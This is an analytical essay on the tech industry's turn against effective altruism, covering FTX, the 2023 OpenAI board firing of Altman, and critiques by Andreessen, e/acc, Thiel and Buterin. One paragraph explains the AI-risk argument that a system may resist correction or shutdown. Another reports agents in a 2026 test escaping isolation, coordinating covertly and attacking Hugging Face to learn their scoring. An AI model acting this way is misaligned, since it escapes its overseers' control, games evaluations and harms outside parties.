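Some of Silicon Valley's most respected investors had trusted Bankman-Fried too. The venture firm Sequoia Capital invested in July 2021, when FTX was valued at $18 billion. On 9 November 2022 the firm wrote off its whole $213.5 million stake and told its own investors it had followed a "rigorous diligence process", according to The Block's *Sequoia says its investment in FTX is now worthless* (2022).

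Less than two months earlier, Sequoia had published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried that presented effective altruism as a point in his favour. A reader who replied to MacAskill's 2022 statement quoted a passage from the profile that describes how MacAskill pitched "earning to give" to Bankman-Fried and calls the logic "airtight". Sequoia deleted the profile on 10 November. The short note that replaced it attributes the trouble to a "liquidity crunch" and does not mention effective altruism.

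MacAskill has named Sequoia's investment as one reason he stopped worrying about the earlier complaints. The investors and the philosophers each made Bankman-Fried look more trustworthy to the other. Both failed, but in different ways. Sequoia was in a position to demand proper accounts and controls before it invested. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told Congress that he had never seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls". Effective altruists knew less about the accounts but had heard more about Bankman-Fried's character. Anyone who condemned the movement on principle for poor judgement would have had to condemn the venture firms as well.

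Marc Andreessen's first known attack on effective altruism came four months after FTX's bankruptcy. Dustin Moskovitz criticised the movement within days of the bankruptcy but continued to fund its causes.

Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, had more reason than most to be angry about FTX, which had competed with his exchange and disgraced their industry. Yet Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quotes him attacking the movement a year later over the dismissal of Sam Altman. Armstrong wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value ("decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down). He may already have been angry about FTX, but his complaint here was about AI and investors' losses.

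David Sacks attacked effective altruism for years and also served as the Trump administration's adviser on both AI and cryptocurrency. He evidently did not think that the FTX fraud, one of the largest in history, had discredited crypto. He could fairly reply that a movement that tells people how to live should answer for a famous follower in a way that a technology need not answer for its users' morals. But that reasoning would make fraud the main charge against effective altruism. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) instead reports Sacks's complaint as being about AI regulation, which he calls part of a push for global control of AI.

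The official attacks of September 2026, almost three years after Bankman-Fried's conviction, had a similar focus. They followed comments by Dario Amodei about slowing AI development, which sent technology shares down. Earlier that year, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had mocked "defective altruism" during a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

FTX's collapse deprived the movement of its richest new patron and much of its prestige, and made founders who had once admired effective altruism less willing to defend it. It also made opponents' attacks easier and more damaging by giving them an example they didn't need to explain. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Roberts could begin his attack by comparing two companies, each run by a man named Sam and linked to effective altruism. But the fraud does not explain why e/acc's founders were hostile months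 before the bankruptcy, or why the attacks grew fiercer long after it and were mostly about AI.

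## Did the OpenAI board crisis discredit effective altruism on the merits?

In November 2023, a year after FTX failed, four directors of OpenAI, two of whom had long-standing ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back. Many people in the technology industry blamed the movement for a second corporate disaster. Critics concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed the company behind ChatGPT for the sake of a doctrine.

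That conclusion confuses the directors' motives with their competence. They may have fired Altman because of effective altruist doctrine or because they thought he was dishonest with them, and in either case they may have handled the dismissal badly. Sworn testimony from 2025 and 2026 makes it easier to judge these claims separately.

### How a nonprofit board could dismiss Altman

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they did not want a single profit-seeking company to control a superintelligence. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis, recounts that four years later they needed more money than donors would give, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $10 billion in that company in January 2023, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. Microsoft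 had no seat on the board that controlled the company, and the directors' job was to put safe AI ahead of investors' returns.

The board had six directors, and four votes were enough to remove Altman. Three of the directors worked at OpenAI: Altman himself; Greg Brockman, the company's president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

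Several directors had left the board earlier in 2023, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The changes on the board can therefore explain the timing of the dismissal without any new dispute about the dangers of AI.

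### Five days in November 2023

The Verge (2026) reports that Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document on Thursday 16 November and dismissed Altman the next day. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They told Altman little more. Lopatto and Field (2026) report from the courtroom that Altman testified he had warned the directors that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. They replied that it was too late to stop it.

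The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned as president. On Saturday, Sutskever told staff that dismissing Altman was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Platformer reports that some employees took this to mean that the board thought Altman was moving too fast. But later that day the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. On Sunday evening Emmett Shear, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive, also denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement on safety.

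By Monday afternoon, more than 95% of the company's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned. Sutskever had apologised for his part in the dismissal, and Microsoft had offered the two men a research division of their own. The board agreed on Tuesday to rehire them. When OpenAI formally reinstated Altman on 29 November, it announced a new board of three that included D'Angelo but not Toner, McCauley or Sutskever (Metz, 2023, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*).

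### How effective altruism got the blame

The directors barely defended themselves in public, so others speculated about their motive. Two of the four had known links to effective altruism, which the FTX fraud had already disgraced. That made the movement a natural suspect, but several writers claimed more than the evidence then supported. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* attributed the decision to a "reactionary ideology" that all the directors seemed to share. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* traced the board's supposed safety concerns to effective altruism's "outsized influence" and added that the movement's leaders were prone to "ethical lapses".

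The most prominent investor to make this argument was Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems whose venture firm held a stake in OpenAI. In The Information, he blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication". He wrote that this could have set back benefits such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked the "fancy titles" of people who thought they understood entrepreneurship, citing Toner's former post at Georgetown.

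When Khosla wrote this, the directors had given no public reason beyond Altman's lack of candour. Outsiders could see which groups the directors belonged to, but not what they had said to each other before the vote. "Misapplication" could also mean that the philosophy was sound and the directors had used it badly, though "religion" suggests that Khosla had little respect for the philosophy or the directors.

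### How many of the directors were effective altruists?

In an article headlined *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy, effective altruism*, the news company Semafor wrote that three board members, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, had "deep ties" to the movement and that Sutskever's views on AI were generally sympathetic to it. Semafor argued that effective altruists lacked practical expertise and were "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms".

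The journalist Garrison Lovely challenged this the next day in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. Lovely agreed that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to the movement, but thought the evidence linking D'Angelo to it was weak. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's main donor, sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana, and had reportedly expressed similar worries about AI. But none of the long-standing effective altruists Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. The movement's online forum had 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo.

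The number of forum posts about someone doesn't show what that person believed, and Lovely's sources had reason to disown a director during a scandal. Even so, Semafor's case for linking D'Angelo to effective altruism rested mostly on business connections, such as a seat on the board of a donor's company. Its description of Sutskever was weaker still, since, as Lovely pointed out, Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had also worried about superintelligent machines.

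Lovely also noticed that Semafor had not disclosed its own connection to Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most notorious donor, who had invested $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch. The omission does not make the article wrong, but it was inconsistent, because Semafor did tell readers that Bankman-Fried had backed a prediction market popular with effective altruists.

OpenAI had made the opposite mistake shortly before the dismissal, when a company spokesman told the website VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists." That was false of Toner and McCauley by any ordinary standard. The fairest count is therefore two of the six directors, or two of the four who voted to remove Altman. Toner and McCauley could not have removed him without Sutskever and D'Angelo.

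### The evidence that it was about honesty

The directors' later accounts are consistent with their original statement. Toner said in an interview that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Testifying at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, she said this had not surprised her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

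Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

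Toner and McCauley had reputations to protect, so the evidence from people outside the movement is more credible. Sutskever opened a 52-page memo for the three outside directors by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He testified that the request for supporting screenshots most likely came from D'Angelo. If so, the director whose ties to effective altruism were most in doubt helped build the case against Altman.

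Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, recalled that "the entire board" had expressed extreme concern about not being told. Zilis is the mother of some of Musk's children, so she was hardly neutral in his lawsuit. Sutskever still owned a valuable stake in OpenAI, so he had little financial reason to damage its chief executive.

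The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar view of the directors' motives after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The firm also found that the board's original public statement had accurately described its reasons.

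OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the full report. Because OpenAI sells AI products, it had an obvious interest in saying that safety was not the problem. The summary also confirmed that the directors had sincerely thought its chief executive was not candid, and that part is more credible because OpenAI had no such interest in saying it.

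None of this proves that the directors were right about Altman, though it is much stronger evidence of what they believed. Altman denied being dishonest, and WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever conceded that he had relied heavily on second-hand information. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman against Musk, but that case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, not whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

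### Where doctrine may have mattered

Honesty and safety are harder to separate than OpenAI's summary suggests, because one of Altman's alleged lies was about a safety check. Sutskever's memo accused him of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the company's safety board. Sutskever later admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it.

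The directors' fears about AI could also have made them more willing to dismiss an executive for evasions that an ordinary board would overlook. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes people close to Altman who questioned whether he could be trusted to lead a transformative technology, as well as to run a company.

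But this standard was not unique to effective altruism. OpenAI's mission required its directors to treat AI as unusually consequential, and Sutskever, who was not part of the movement, applied the same standard. He testified that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence, 97.9 WEVE reports. Altman told the court that he had helped to start OpenAI partly because he believed no one person should control such a technology.

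The best evidence for the doctrinal explanation comes from what happened after the dismissal. Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever recalled her putting it even more directly. This must have sounded fanatical to employees whose jobs and shares were at risk.

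Toner's remark was, however, a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose. A nonprofit that exists to make AI benefit humanity could, in principle, do more good by closing its business than by running it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that this was "definitely" not one of them. The remark shows how far Toner would take the mission once the crisis had begun, but not that she voted to dismiss Altman to stop OpenAI's work.

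Toner's dealings with Anthropic also looked suspicious. In October 2023 she published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. The weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. She testified that making Dario Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*.

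Anthropic had taken money from some of the movement's richest donors, so a merger would have suited anyone who wanted effective altruists to have more influence over AI. But the talks were extremely brief, and Sutskever did not know which side had proposed them. He also recalled that none of the other directors objected, which would include D'Angelo. By then OpenAI had no permanent chief executive and the board was facing a revolt, so it had practical reasons to consult a rival whose leaders used to work at OpenAI. The talks may show whom Toner trusted, but they do not show that she had planned a takeover before the vote.

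Before the crisis, OpenAI had denied having any effective altruists on its board. Two years later, its lawyers evidently thought the connection was useful. At Sutskever's deposition, one of them asked about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest foundation, about Holden Karnofsky's links to it, and about Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's association.

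### A badly handled dismissal

Even people who shared the directors' doubts about Altman criticised how the board removed him. WilmerHale found that the directors had hurried, had warned none of the people they most needed to consult, and had not held a full inquiry or let Altman respond. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against him, said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She wanted him back because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

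Sutskever's deposition shows how little the directors had checked. His memo named several people the board might want to talk to, but he could not recall discussing this with the other directors. The memo also repeated a story that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear".

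The board may have needed secrecy to reach a vote, but it had almost no allies afterwards as a result. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the decision. The directors were also slow to see that a company with a nonprofit's charter still needed its investors' money and its staff's consent. They had interrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so many of the people who signed the letter had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman.

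Sutskever blamed the haste on a board that was "inexperienced" in such matters. This partly supports Semafor's complaint about effective altruists in boardrooms. Open Philanthropy had hoped to influence OpenAI through Karnofsky's seat on the board, but people who care about safety do not necessarily know how to remove a popular chief executive. The donor Jaan Tallinn told Semafor that he was now questioning the merits of running companies on effective altruist principles.

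But inexperience doesn't explain all of the board's mistakes, and directors without ties to the movement made them too. D'Angelo had founded a large technology company and sat on Asana's board. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and knew its employees far better than Toner or McCauley did, yet he misjudged them too. Lovely asked whether critics really believed that two effective altruists had made their more experienced colleagues incompetent.

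### Would investors have accepted the same decision from another board?

Khosla's own argument suggests that he would not. He claims in his article that the best companies are led by their founders, and that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones". This is an objection to almost any board that removes a founder, whatever its members think about AI. He also presented the crisis as an example of what he already believed, that the wrong boards can damage companies. He used effective altruism to explain this board's behaviour, but his case for Altman did not depend on it.

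Khosla also had a financial reason to object. He was OpenAI's first venture investor, as he told his readers, and much of his investment's value seemed to depend on Altman, the chief executive he was defending. He may well have believed what he wrote, but if bad governance had been his main concern, he would have had to take seriously the possibility that Altman was withholding information from his board. Khosla acknowledged that "abuse happens" under founders and judged the risk worth taking.

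Other people opposed Altman's dismissal for reasons that did not depend on effective altruism. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was instrumental in Altman's return and in choosing the new board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, but signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed. If a board with no ties to effective altruism had dismissed Altman in the same way, Microsoft, the staff and Khosla would probably have reacted similarly.

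Critics might have used milder language about a board of consultants, which would have been accused of incompetence. Khosla accused OpenAI's board of following a religion, and Brian Armstrong suspected a coup by effective altruists. This focus on the directors' beliefs was probably the crisis's main contribution to the turn against effective altruism, because it persuaded people with no interest in moral philosophy that the movement's members could cost them a great deal of money.

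There was a fair case for choosing more experienced directors and requiring a proper inquiry before they removed anyone. The new board's reforms in March 2024 included governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline, which would make sense whatever the directors' philosophy. The case against effective altruism's ideas was much weaker. Two effective altruists helped to handle the firing badly, but the best evidence is that they and their colleagues acted because they did not trust Altman. By blaming a "religion", his investors could dismiss that complaint without finding out whether it was true.

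## Did technologists reject its ideas on principle?

Some technologists objected to effective altruism, or to its view of AI, for reasons that would have applied even if Sam Bankman-Fried had been honest and OpenAI's board competent. Most of these objections concern existential risk rather than malaria nets or the 10% pledge. The critics doubt that AI could threaten humanity, or fear that efforts to prevent a catastrophe would do more harm than AI itself.

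### Is the fear of extinction a mistake?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) made the best-known case that the idea of AI deciding to kill us is a "category error", meaning that it credits a thing with properties that things of its kind cannot have. He described AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and thought it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He argued that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution gave them that drive, and that a computer program has no such history.

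He also called the fear unscientific. He asked what hypothesis the believers were testing, what would refute it and how anyone would know that danger was close. He said their main answer was that nobody could prove the catastrophe would not happen, yet some of them wanted extreme measures, including airstrikes on data centres. He was referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should ban the largest training runs and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban.

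Andreessen thought that evidence could not account for such strong convictions, so he looked for other explanations. He suggested that some AI developers stress the danger of their work to boast about its importance, and that some researchers are paid to worry. He compared the movement as a whole to a millenarian cult, which expects an upheaval to destroy the present order and prove its believers right. He listed Bankman-Fried among the movement's former donors, but the comparison does not depend on the fraud.

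Past predictions of the end of the world have all failed, so this one's resemblance to them is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether the prediction is true. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, complained in his notes on Andreessen's essay that Andreessen had resorted to name-calling instead of giving an answer. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but mere code when discussing its dangers.

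A bigger problem with the claim that AI "doesn't want" anything is that the argument for AI risk does not require machines to be alive or to feel desire. A chess program captures its opponent's queen without having any feelings about winning. Companies train AI systems to achieve objectives, and almost any objective is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and information. A system also cannot achieve its objective after someone switches it off. A system that plans well enough will take this into account, and if its objective differs from what its makers intended, it may resist their attempts to correct it.

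In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a fellow venture investor wrote that Andreessen had packed a remarkable number of questionable assumptions into one sentence. A sceptic would do better to dispute the steps of the argument than to compare AI to a toaster. For instance, trained systems may not have stable objectives, or engineers may catch the errors while they are still harmless.

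Events in 2026 have made the toaster comparison harder to defend. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test calculated their scores. The attack came nowhere near causing extinction, and it does not show that the agents were hostile to people, but it does show that software can pursue an aim its makers did not intend without being alive.

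The incident also weakens the charge that the fear is untestable. Researchers can't run an experiment on human extinction, but they can test for steps that might lead to it, such as AI systems deceiving their overseers or getting around controls. Andreessen's optimism is no easier to refute. He wrote that technology does not destroy jobs "and never will", and no evidence available today could disprove a claim about all of the future. The underlying disagreement is about who should have to prove their case first, those building a powerful technology or those who want to slow it down.

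### What does delay cost?

Andreessen (2023) argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that caution about technology kills people. He described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and listed "existential risk" first among its names, ahead of "sustainability" and "tech ethics". In his main example, nuclear power, he blamed the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, for preventing the wide use of reactors. He called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He expected that delaying AI would lead to deaths from disease and car crashes that the technology could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder".

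This reasoning is closer to effective altruism than it looks, because Andreessen, like Peter Singer in his drowning child thought experiment, asks people to take responsibility for deaths they could have prevented. But anyone who counts the deaths caused by delay also has to count those it might prevent. Suppose slowing AI by a year would cause eight million deaths. About eight billion people are alive, so the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.1 percentage points. The charge of murder therefore depends on the claim in his June essay that the danger is imaginary.

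Nick Bostrom had weighed the same trade-off in 2003, counting future people as well. A year's delay loses a tiny fraction of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Andreessen also looks forward to a vast future population, with 50 billion people on Earth and many more on other planets. He accepts that future generations matter but thinks growth is the way to serve them.

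He also presents innovation as an alternative to philanthropy. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he writes that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of its economic value, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic" by a ratio of 50 to one. If so, a founder might do more good by building a company than by giving money away. But the 2% figure is an average, and it doesn't show who receives the other 98%. GiveWell looks for people who are too poor for markets to serve well, and a thriving software industry may do little for a child who needs a malaria net this year.

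### What did effective accelerationists believe?

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints". The first two, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", are founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc). They want faster progress for different reasons than Andreessen does.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* draws on work by the physicist Jeremy England to argue that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up. It treats life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this. On this view, the universe favours the growth of intelligence, and people should promote that growth.

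Their claim that regulation slows progress by suppressing variety comes from biology. According to a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. The founders apply the theorem to companies and cultures. They add that no central authority can observe enough of a complex society to steer it well.

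Effective accelerationists (e/acc) took the word "effective" from effective altruism, along with its interest in civilisation's very long-term future and its willingness to choose a life's work by reasoning from first principles. They rejected its guilt and pessimism. In a March 2023 discussion transcribed by diyhpl.us, Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, said that talented friends had lost hope after reading too much of LessWrong and Yudkowsky, and that he had designed e/acc to spread optimism instead.

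Bayeslord's best argument was that someone might write sensible rules for tomorrow or next week, but the idea of doing so for thousands or millions of years was "laughable". This is a serious objection to longtermism, because a donor who cannot foresee the distant effects of a grant cannot know that it will do good. The objection matters much less for AI safety if the danger could arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today.

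The argument from physics is less persuasive, because something isn't good just because nature tends towards it. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to nourish other living things. Fisher's theorem doesn't show what is good either, since "fitness" in biology means success at reproducing, which a virus can also have.

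E/acc also fits badly with Andreessen's reassurances. He promises that people will remain the masters of technology, but Verdon and Bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance" to biological life and expect intelligence to move into other materials. Andreessen also maintained that AI is exempt from the struggle for survival, which cannot be true if evolution favours the most capable intelligence, whatever it is made of. Amjad Masad of Replit said in the same March discussion that AI works because its makers did not write its inner workings and "can't control it", which he thought was "amazing". These allies of Andreessen accepted part of the safety researchers' forecast and welcomed it.

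### Would preventing catastrophe require tyranny?

Andreessen made a stronger argument in his June essay, one that holds even if AI is dangerous. He wrote that anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and papers, so stopping it might take a world government that monitored every computer, which would leave no free society to protect.

Bostrom had described something similar in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or mixed in their effects, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear bombs happened to need rare materials and a large industry. If anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery, some people among the world's billions would do it, and punishing them afterwards would be useless. Governments would have to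 stop them beforehand, which could mean watching everyone all the time. Where the danger came from rival states, the world would need an authority able to restrain them.

This is the paper that alarmed Bayeslord, but Bostrom's conclusion is more guarded than Bayeslord's reading. Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is a reason to want such powers, and that the reason is stronger the more likely a black ball is, but he warns that governments could abuse those powers.

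Peter Thiel has developed the opposing case furthest, in religious terms. In an interview with the Hoover Institution in October 2024, he discussed novels from about a century ago in which the Antichrist, a figure from Christian prophecy, comes to rule the world. The novelists never explained how one man could persuade everybody to submit. Thiel thinks modern technology supplies the explanation, because a ruler who talked constantly about Armageddon could offer "peace and safety" in exchange for total power. To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, that ruler would have to monitor "every keystroke". No outside power could check such a state, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad.

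Thiel said that the Antichrist would probably appear as a great humanitarian, perhaps "as an effective altruist". He said it is good to act like the Good Samaritan, but that a state that forces everyone to do so produces something close to the opposite.

Thiel's language has since become harsher. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he called Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. A year later, according to Tuddenham's *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (2026), he told an audience in Nashville that effective altruism had "brainwashed" a significant portion of the people working on AI.

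Thiel's theological case contains a familiar argument about priorities. He told the Hoover Institution that people should worry about both Armageddon and a world state, but much more about the world state, because "no one's worried about it". Effective altruists also favour neglected problems, but they had not neglected this one. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom co-edited in 2008, includes a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of a totalitarian world government. The usual definition of existential risk covers permanent tyranny as well as extinction.

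Thiel also concedes that the technologies are dangerous. But he thinks doing without them is more dangerous, because people in a stagnant economy fight over what there is, and their politics becomes autocratic. William MacAskill has himself given similar warnings about stagnation. The dispute is therefore about how likely each disaster is, and Thiel gives no estimate for either. He says we should look for a third way between them, but Reason notes that in his lectures he declined to offer a "systematic formula" for one.

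Most proposals for AI safety are far less intrusive than monitoring keystrokes. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which a government can inspect much as it inspects power stations. The 2023 open letter called only for a temporary pause. But Thiel's argument becomes stronger as AI gets cheaper, because rules for a few companies cannot contain a system that anyone can run at home.

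Bayeslord wanted powerful models to be released widely. In the diyhpl.us transcript, he argues that a few secret systems surrounded by an unprepared public are more dangerous than new abilities that reach everyone at about the same time. Wide release would work if defenders gained at least as much from AI as attackers did, but it would fail against a weapon that only has to succeed once.

Private individuals, like governments, can hold unaccountable power. Andreessen's manifesto condemns unelected experts who play God with other people's lives and never suffer the consequences. A reply in NonZero Newsletter pointed out that this description also fits a billionaire with abstract theories about the future of humanity.

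### Buterin's third way

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, accepts large parts of both sides' arguments. In "My techno-optimism", his November 2023 response to Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed that technology has been enormously good for people and that delaying it does great harm. But he regarded AI as an exception because it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses ours, and he took the risk of extinction seriously. He also feared any plan that would put AI in the hands of one company or government. In polls he ran on Twitter, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly over it. His followers don't represent the public, but many of them are the kind of technologists that e/acc hoped to recruit.

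He called his alternative "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralised. He argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up, starting with those that make attacks less damaging. Vaccines and better air filters would limit an engineered pandemic, for example, and secure software would limit a cyberattack. If a single malicious person can do less harm, a state has less reason to watch everybody, so d/acc answers Bostrom's dilemma without denying that black balls exist.

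Defence is a weaker answer to an AI that can outthink the people defending themselves, and Buterin came to accept that it might not be enough. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested making the users of AI legally liable for harm. If that failed, he was prepared to consider some central control, which he had devoted his career to avoiding. Industrial-scale computer chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running, which would let the world cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The bodies could authorise all of the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to favour a friend.

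Buterin had already given money to Yudkowsky's institute, so he was never a typical opponent of the movement. But his essays show that a technologist can fear concentrated power as much as Thiel does and still want to slow AI down in an emergency.

### Too much confidence in the numbers

Venkatesh Rao, an independent blogger rather than an investor, objects in *EA Safety* (2026) to the way effective altruists think in general, with AI as the most important example. He has written alongside the rationalists for nearly 20 years and counts many of them as friends. He says he used to regard them as harmless but now considers them too powerful to ignore.

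He groups effective altruists, rationalists and parts of the AI industry together as the "EA formation". He does not think their aims are generally bad, but he objects to how they combine very abstract moral reasoning with a strong urge to act on the results. In his view, they are good at expressing doubt within a model, for example by lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, but much worse at doubting the model itself, which determines what has value, what counts as evidence and who gets to set priorities. People in other cultures or practical trades may know things that the model cannot represent.

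MacAskill and other philosophers in the movement have written at length about uncertainty between moral theories. One proposal is to give each theory a probability and choose the action with the best expected result. Rao would probably object to this too, since he accuses the movement of treating conflicts between values that cannot be compared as problems that better analysis could solve. His objection also applies to the estimate that saving a child's life costs $5,500, but much less strongly than to estimates of AI risk, because researchers can check whether the nets worked. It gives no reason to think that AI is safe, since anyone who distrusts precise forecasts of catastrophe should be just as wary of confident promises that none will happen.

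### Did they believe it before it paid?

Andreessen's optimism is older than the AI boom. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* places his June 2023 essay in a series with *Why Software Is Eating the World* (2011) and *It's Time to Build* (2020). He dismissed worries about AI alignment seven months before ChatGPT came out, and he has not softened since. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, defended the manifesto on their firm's podcast, and the firm reposted the episode in January 2026. This is good evidence that he did not invent his beliefs to protect his AI investments. But he was already a venture capitalist in 2011, so this record includes no period when he praised technology without also profiting from it.

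Verdon's case is similar. His public hostility to AI safety goes back at least to mid-2022, when e/acc was a joke among a few friends and he had no obvious reward to gain from it. By the time *Forbes* identified him, he had a business to promote. *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) describes him as the founder of an AI start-up called Extropic.

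Thiel's record is less consistent. His foundation once helped pay for Yudkowsky's research, but he now counts Yudkowsky among the Antichrist's legionnaires. He warns about a surveillance state, yet he co-founded Palantir, which supplies governments with data-analysis software. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) reports that 13 former Palantir employees had urged the company to stop working for the Trump administration because they feared officials could misuse its tools for political targeting. Tuddenham adds that Thiel's critics think his Antichrist looks a lot like the people who want to regulate his businesses.

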